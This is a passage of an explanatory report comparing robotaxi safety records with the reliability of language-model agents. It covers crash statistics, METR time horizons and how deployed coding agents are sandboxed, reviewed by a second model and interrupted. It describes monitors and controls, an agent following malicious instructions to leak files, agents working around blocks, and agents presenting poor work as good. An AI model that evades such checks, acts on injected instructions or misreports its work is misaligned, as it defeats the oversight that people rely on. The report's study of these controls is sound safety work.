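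Homes are much more varied. When the robotics company 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, it offered to have its staff operate the robot remotely for chores it couldn't yet do. Owners could choose when staff took control and which parts of the home were off limits. In a Wall Street Journal demonstration at the time, a person controlled the robot throughout, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes.

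During such a chore, one person can operate only one robot. If operators cost an illustrative $15 an hour, about 33 hours of teleoperation a month, or roughly an hour a day, would use up the $499 monthly rental fee. The business would therefore need its robots to learn quickly from these sessions, or its customers to need little teleoperated housework. Physical Intelligence's use of corrections suggests that robots can learn particular tasks this way, but each new home may also bring new tasks.

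A fleet with more robots than people needs a rule for which robots to help first. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) continually rank the robots by how much they need attention, using signs such as a broken safety limit or high uncertainty in a robot's model. Their method assigns the available people to the robots at the top, then uses their corrections to train a policy that all the robots share.

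With 100 simulated robots, the researchers' best method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives. They also tested the approach on four real robot arms pushing blocks, with two people helping remotely. A good ranking can let a small staff accomplish much more, but only if the robots that need help appear near the top, and a robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing may never rank that high.

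## What the road safety record shows

Restrictions, fallbacks and human help all affect how often a robotaxi service hurts someone. Crash records are the best public measure of the risk that remains, and one company's cars have now driven far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers.

### How many miles it takes to prove a low rate

Suppose a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile. If every mile carries the same small risk, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, or very nearly e^(−rn). To be 95% confident, we rule out every rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

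e^(−rn) = 0.05

so rn is the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. The true rate is therefore below about 3/n. This "rule of three" also gave the earlier limits for school buses and dark traffic signals.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to the US death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that their rate is lower. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

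Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that accurately measuring safety might be impossible until a great many of the cars were on the road. This is roughly what happened with Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly all of them after opening its service to the public. At about four million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million within days.

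Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would only show that the rate was below about 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the national figure. With one death, the upper limit would be about 1.75.

The national figure is also a poor match for city streets. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted the human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes on non-freeway roads in the urban areas where Waymo operates. Their figures work out at about 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than that. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles the study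 covers, but average human drivers would also have none over that distance about a third of the time.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Injuries are common enough to give a much clearer answer. Waymo's latest comparison covers the same 271.3 million miles, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes all crashes, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
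|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals are calculated from the counts. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

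Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, again without freeways. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles are both in the total. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. For the "any reported injury" row, it also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

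Waymo's researchers have published this method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, with results at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The 271.3-million-mile figures come from applying the same method to newer data and have not been peer-reviewed.

Teoh and colleagues instead read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%). IIHS has submitted this study to a journal.

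### Objections to the comparison

Some critics doubt the human benchmark, and in San Francisco the choice of benchmark matters a lot. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate 1.27. Without its adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure falls to about 4.6. The same change makes the two benchmarks almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so the remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes mostly from geography. The IIHS figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars usually drive.

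Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 0.67, which is 90% below the company's own benchmark but only about 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The IIHS comparison disadvantages Waymo because it sets all of the company's reported injuries against only those human crashes that were reported to the police. Waymo's rate in San Francisco therefore looks reliably lower than the human rate, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

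Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes across all US operators with crashes involving human drivers, and estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash causes an injury. Of all the driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, but the figure was 44% when someone was in the driverless car.

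Waymo replies that its comparison counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not a car is empty. This is a good reply, because the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. As a rough check using Jang's figures, if Waymo's injury crashes rose by the ratio of 44 to 28, its reduction would drop from 82% to about 72%. Also removing the allowance for unreported human crashes would lower it to about 59%.

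The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo responds that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare against either the average or a higher standard, but warn that beating the average doesn't by itself make a service safe. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles used a somewhat higher standard, human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers. No one has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone.

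Finally, the results apply only to the roads studied. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones, and none of its five areas gets much snow.

### What other operators disclose

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for this kind of calculation. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that American companies must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

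In July 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than a day. By the rule of three, Tesla's figure shows only that notable incidents happen less than about once in 127,000 miles, and it is unclear what counts as "notable". At the crash rate Waymo uses as its human benchmark for Austin, average drivers would cover 380,000 miles without an injury crash about 29% of the time.

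The less favourable figures for Tesla are also hard to interpret. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and called this nearly four times the human rate. But companies have to report minor contacts that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the ratio may be far too high.

Tesla's two-seat Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver on board. Calculating crash rates would require the miles driven in each kind of driving.

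Until May 2026, Tesla also withheld its descriptions of what happened in each crash. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) reports that the released descriptions showed remote operators were involved in two low-speed crashes in Austin. Human help can therefore lead to crashes as well as prevent them.

Comparing Pony.ai's crash rate with that of human drivers would require its driverless miles, its crashes under a stated definition, and a human crash rate for the same streets. The Chinese operator told investors how many vehicles it wanted each remote assistant to support, but that staffing target provides none of these figures, and the American crash reports don't cover its service in China.

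### A safe service can have an uncovered tail

Waymo's crash rate depends on its whole service. The software drives, the company decides which roads to use, the car stops when it can't continue, and remote assistants respond to its requests for help. Any of these can prevent a crash and lower the rate, so a low rate doesn't show how many rare situations the software can handle by itself.

Software can handle rare situations worse than people do and still have far fewer crashes overall. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, 3.8 of them in ordinary situations and 0.2 in rare ones. A car that avoids 90% of the ordinary crashes but has five times as many of the rare ones would have 0.38 + 1.0 = 1.38 crashes per million miles, about a third of the human total. This is plausible because so many human crashes have ordinary causes. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing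 that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%.

Waymo draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that its crash rates wouldn't be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a driver running a red light. The argument is sound for sudden hazards like these. A remote assistant needs seconds to answer, so only the software can brake in time, and the 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians is good evidence that it covers most such encounters.

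The argument is much weaker when the car has time to wait. If a car stops at a confusing lane closure and a person tells it which way to go, the crash record looks the same as if the software had worked out the route itself. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the figures on human help that the companies refused to give Senator Markey.

### Crashes, blocked roads and broken rules

A service can reduce its injury crashes while blocking traffic more often. If developers program a car to stop at a lower level of uncertainty, it will probably hit fewer people, but it will also spend more time stopped in the road. Waymo's comparison includes a stopped car only if a crash follows, so it omits the ambulance that Waymo's cars delayed for 40 minutes during the San Francisco power cut.

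Stopping may still affect which crashes occur. Jang found that the driverless car was stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. In crashes between vehicles crossing at an intersection, the figures were 20% and 0.4%. These percentages don't distinguish a car waiting properly from one that had stopped in a bad place. Waymo's reduction in injuries is smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%, and these make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. In most rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the other driver hits the driverless car.

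Rule violations can also rise without affecting the injury figures. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to its original school bus fault, so the fault added nothing to its injury count. But 12 passes without a collision show only that fewer than about 22% of such passes end in one, again with 95% confidence. Violations are an early warning of a danger that may not hurt anyone for many more miles. They also matter in themselves, since children and bus drivers rely on other vehicles to stop.

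Some changes could improve one measure and worsen another. Waymo's reduced checks at dark traffic signals, for example, could ease congestion but lead to more bad crossings. A regulator who looked only at injury crashes or only at blocked roads could miss one of these effects.

### Old miles and new software

The rule of three assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini describes as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used" (in a message quoted by Jones, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Robotaxi companies regularly change both. Waymo's August 2025 software release introduced the school bus fault into a service with a long record, and miles driven with the earlier software could not have revealed it.

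Suppose a major release runs for eight weeks at four million miles a week. If no one died in those 32 million miles, that would show only that the release's death rate was below about 9.4 per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If developers counted only each release's own miles, the next release would start again from zero.

Adding all the miles together gives narrower intervals, but it can hide a recent change. If a fleet had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over its first 250 million miles, and a new release doubled the rate for the next 10 million, the overall rate would rise only to about 0.70.

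Waymo defends pooling its releases by arguing that researchers do the same for other safety technology and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. The second point is substantial, since about 100 million of its 271.3 million miles came in the first half of 2026. Waymo also assesses each release before deployment, partly in simulation.

Miles driven before a release are still some evidence of its safety if it leaves most of the driving behaviour unchanged, as many releases probably do. They are weaker evidence when the company replaces a major part of the software, moves it to a new vehicle or starts using new kinds of road. Waymo began testing its sixth-generation system on a Hyundai in the summer of 2026, with a specialist on board. The older cars' record applies to the Hyundai only to the extent that it drives as they do, and their crash totals can't show how similar the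 driving is.

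## How reliable language-model agents are

Language-model agents have no equivalent of the injury crashes per million miles used to measure the safety of self-driving cars. They do many kinds of work, mostly inside companies, and outsiders seldom learn how often they fail. The best-known measure of what they can do alone is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate.

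### What a time horizon measures

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the two hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long the agent can run on its own. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

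METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes an average of their successful times. The suite it used until recently had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and none took more than 30 hours. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

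Here, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026), or grew a little more than threefold a year.

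The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the earlier results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

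Long tasks are the main difficulty, because having people do them is expensive. In the earlier suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates too. A few tasks can also change a result considerably. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because the model had done so well on a few of them.

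### How long a task an agent can do 99% of the time

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a success rate much higher than 50%. METR also reports 80% horizons, but not 99% ones. It says measuring those would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Also, if marking errors made 2% of the tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, so its 99% horizon would be zero.

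By the rule of three, METR would need an agent to complete about 300 different tasks of a given length without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time at that length. METR's earlier suite had fewer tasks than that across all lengths.

METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at very similar rates. But we can estimate its current length only by extending a curve that METR fitted mostly to much less reliable performance, and the estimate depends heavily on which curve we choose.

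One family of curves comes from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long patients live or machines last. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent makes a fatal mistake in the next minute of the task, if it hasn't already made one. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that this rate is constant, which would give an agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. In this report's terms, every minute of work would carry the same small risk of meeting a situation the agent can't handle.

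Gus Hamilton then tested a more flexible version, known as the Weibull model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

S(t) is the success rate on a task of length t. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for the human professionals. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts that the assumption of a constant hazard was probably wrong.

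To find the 99% horizon, we set S(t) to 0.99. Then (t/h)^k must equal log₂(1/0.99), which is about 0.0145, and so

t = h × 0.0145^(1/k)

For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model gives:

| | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (human professionals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 45 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
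| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The 16-hour horizon is an illustrative figure that wasn't measured on a current model. METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier suite. The horizons in the table are proportional to h, so an agent with h = 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes at k = 1 and about two minutes at k = 0.6.

A lower k is therefore worse for short tasks and better for long ones. Taken literally, the 0.6-second figure for people is absurd, since hardly any task is that short. It is a reason not to trust any of these curves so far from the data.

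METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. According to Ord, it makes the 99% horizon about 20 times as long, which would make it about 17 minutes instead of 50 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible beforehand, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". If the 99% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 20 equals about 16 months of progress.

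Hamilton's results do support METR's expectation about the trend. The value of k hardly changed as models improved, and if k is constant, the 99% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both grow at the same rate. There is therefore some reason to think that agents are rapidly becoming more reliable at short tasks, even though we don't know how reliable they are.

The falling hazard rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. METR records whether the agent passed, not when it went wrong, so the hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. The same pattern would appear if tasks of equal length differed greatly in difficulty. For example, if an agent always passes a fifth of the tasks at every length, its average success rate will never fall below 20%, even if its hazard rate is constant on each of the other tasks.

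METR found that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, on which the fitted curve predicts almost certain success, and that these few failures flatten the whole curve. When it recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's results as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Making fewer simple mistakes would therefore have lowered the model's headline figure, the 50% horizon. Such mistakes would keep an agent below 99% reliability, so research on rare failures should examine them directly.

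### Failing half the time or failing at half the tasks

An agent with a 50% success rate could have an even chance on every task, or it could always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the other half. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, was in between. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

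Two measures of repeated attempts bring out the difference. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent's chance of success on one task is p, then pass^k for that task is p^k, and the overall figure is the average across tasks. Here is what eight attempts would give for three agents that all have an average success rate of 50%:

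| Agent | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always succeeds at half, never at the other half | 50% | 50% |
| A third always, a third never, a third at even chances | 67% | 33% |

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents deal with simulated customers under a company's rules. Pass^k measures how often an agent completes the same task correctly in all k attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, handled fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks correctly in all eight attempts. The measure suits customer service because many customers make the same request and each needs it handled correctly.

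Whether random or consistent failures are worse depends on how the agent is used. If a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, random failures only mean more attempts. Retrying doesn't help with a task the agent always fails, but consistent failures are much easier to route around. A company that runs the same jobs every week can find out which ones its agent can't do and give those to people.

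This works only for tasks that come up repeatedly. When a request is the first of its kind, the company has no record of whether the agent always passes or always fails such tasks. Even on a familiar task, a clean record may be weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. METR usually makes six to eight attempts at each task, and an agent that succeeds six times out of six could still have a failure rate as high as 39% (the upper bound at 95% confidence).

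### Whether reliability rises with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that a single success rate leaves out most of what a user needs to know. They borrow ideas from the engineering of aircraft and other dangerous machines, and propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task. Pass^k measures one part of this, whether the agent succeeds every time. Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change slightly, for example when a user phrases a request differently or a tool returns an error. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results, so that it or its user can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Safety here means how much harm the failures do. A success rate doesn't measure this, because it counts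 leaving a file unsorted and deleting it as equal failures.

They tested 14 models on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant has to answer by searching the web and using tools. Newer models were clearly more accurate but only a little more reliable. This is a good reason not to treat a rising success rate as proof that agents are ready to work alone. However, the tests predate the GPT-6 models, and two benchmarks are a small sample of the work agents do.

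Predictability matters most for handing hard cases to people. Suppose one agent gets 90 out of 100 requests right and gives no sign of which ten are wrong. Another gets only 80 right but flags 18 of its 20 failures for a person to handle. The second agent covers fewer requests by itself, but a company may reasonably prefer it because it leaves two undetected errors instead of ten.

### Work that software can't mark

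Most of METR's tasks have had answers that a program can check. Developers have used reinforcement learning to make models much better at such tasks, particularly in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

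The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. A few tasks of this kind can't establish a growth rate, and there may be no good way to estimate how long they would take a person. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

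Agents may still be able to do some tasks without fast feedback, but their record on tasks with clear, quick feedback is weak evidence of how well they do tasks without it. Many rare situations in office work lack such feedback. For instance, when two instructions from a manager conflict, no test program can determine which one the agent should have followed, and the manager may not notice the wrong choice for weeks.

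### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies' own records show how agents perform on real work rather than tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

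*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A company could therefore get results much better than the average by choosing which types of work to give to agents.

The figures are an imperfect measure of improvement because the mix of tasks changed. OpenAI's researchers may have learned which jobs to give to agents. They may also have started delegating harder ones, which would hide some of the progress.

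We can roughly estimate OpenAI's internal horizon by fitting the survival formula to these results. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, the 50% horizon was about 37 minutes in March and 2.3 hours in October. It doubled about every 3.7 months, almost the same rate that METR found, but was still far shorter than a working week. The estimate is rough because two results are just enough to fix the curve's two parameters, with none left to test it.

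In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, calculates an even larger gap for 80% success. He finds that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the horizons in Naam's analysis are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The rough calculation above shows no such slowdown, but it starts in March and uses the 50% horizon, for which the data are better.

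Part of the gap probably arises because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR's professionals come to each task with little or no background, like a new contractor, whereas OpenAI's estimates concern its own research work. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer ten. But the agent may lack that background too, so its failures are just as real for the researcher who delegated the job, however the time is measured.

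METR also describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. For example, code may pass every test but be too badly organised for a colleague to maintain. One weakness of Naam's comparison is that its METR horizons come partly from converting scores on another index. Still, both companies' records suggest that a horizon measured on tidy tasks greatly overstates how long an agent can work on real ones.

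### Work tasks at Epoch AI

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI compared six models as agents on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

This standard is demanding, and work that falls just short of it may still save an employee hours. But someone has to find and correct the shortcomings, so the agent has assisted with the task rather than covered it. How much checking this takes depends partly on how honestly the agent describes its work. A person can take over if the agent reports that it has made little progress, but gets no signal to step in when the agent presents a poor result as a good one.

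### How often people fail

People fail too, so an employer deciding whether to use an agent should compare it with the person who would otherwise do the work, just as a city would compare robotaxis with human drivers.

METR's standard method makes people look more reliable than they were, because it takes the human time for a task from successful attempts only. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, since the successful times understate the difficulty of tasks that many professionals fail. At the current growth rate, that increase equals only about two months of progress.

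People fail at even trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, according to research METR mentions. An agent that succeeded at such tasks 99% of the time would therefore be roughly as reliable as a person, and requiring 99.99% would hold it to a standard no employee meets.

Offices work despite these errors because other people catch many of them. A fair comparison of people and agents should therefore count the errors that remain after review. Suppose a person makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 jobs and a reviewer catches 15, so five reach customers. An agent could make only ten mistakes in the same number of jobs, but if they look convincing and the reviewer catches just three, seven reach customers.

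Agents can also make the same mistake as one another, like the Waymo cars that drove into the same kind of lane closure. A thousand copies of one model may all misread an unusual instruction the same way on the same day, so even if each agent fails only as often as a person on average, many failures at once can be much more likely.

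## How deployed language-model agents are limited, checked and interrupted

Nobody knows how reliable agents are at the 99% level, but companies already deploy them to change code, run commands on computers and answer customers. These companies limit the possible damage with much the same methods as robotaxi operators. They can also undo what an agent did, which isn't possible with a car.

### One action from request to undo

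Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the company's coding agent, Claude Code, can take without a check. Suppose a developer asks it to clean up a project's old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent can read and search files freely because those actions change nothing and are on an allowlist, a list of permitted actions. It can also edit files inside the project folder because the developer can review and reverse the changes using version control, software that stores earlier versions of the code.

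The agent then issues a command to delete several branches from the team's shared server. This could destroy colleagues' work, so a second model reviews the command before it runs. The second model should block the command, since the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent is then told that the command was blocked, and instructed to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and the developer decides what to do. If no one is present, the program shuts down instead.

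Many deployments also use a sandbox, which limits the files and servers that an agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, an agent following malicious instructions could send out private files, and without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, so even a good sandbox leaves some risk.

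The allowlist and the sandbox correspond to a car's operational design domain because they exclude actions beforehand. Refusing an action and looking for a safer one is a fallback, as is shutting down. A prompt to the developer is a request for human help. The boundary can also include a middle category for unlisted cases. For example, OpenAI lets its own coding agents contact expected sites, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

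*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took inside the company. 9,280 of them stayed within the sandbox. A reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

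Approving all 720 requests by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken a person two hours. The three that reached a person would take half a minute. Three in 10,000 is the share of actions that reached a person, not the failure rate. Some of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes, and a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from writing bad code inside it.

### How long agents run and who stops them

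The most detailed public data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The researchers sampled about a million individual actions by customers' agents and studied complete sessions of Claude Code. They couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

Each turn was measured from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, which gives a running time rather than a time horizon. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025, but that figure then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

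Newer data from other sources show longer runs. The equivalent figure in Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is 94 minutes, with a median of one minute. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports almost an hour, based on nearly 18,000 sessions by open-source developers. The three groups of users differ too much to calculate a growth rate from these figures.

Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

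That is plausible, but heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. The data on approvals cover people who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged at least five a day. Interruptions per turn can also rise without users supervising more closely. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as beginners' turns, experienced users interrupt slightly less often per action.

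Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most commonly, in 35% of cases, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches. These findings suggest that the model has some ability to detect when it needs help, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask at the wrong moments.

Baumann and colleagues found instead that agents rarely asked for clarification, even though about 69% of their data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted only 4.5% of turns but objected to the result in another 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. Users therefore mostly supervised the agent after it had acted. That works well for code, which they can change before using it, but not for an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, but at that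 rate an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

### Approving by habit

A permission prompt prevents a mistake only if the person reads it and understands what the action would do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

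An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a coding environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with a real database to protect might do better. But that doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, which is what we would expect if people were approving by habit.

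People who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger is apparently not enough to make developers check actions carefully.

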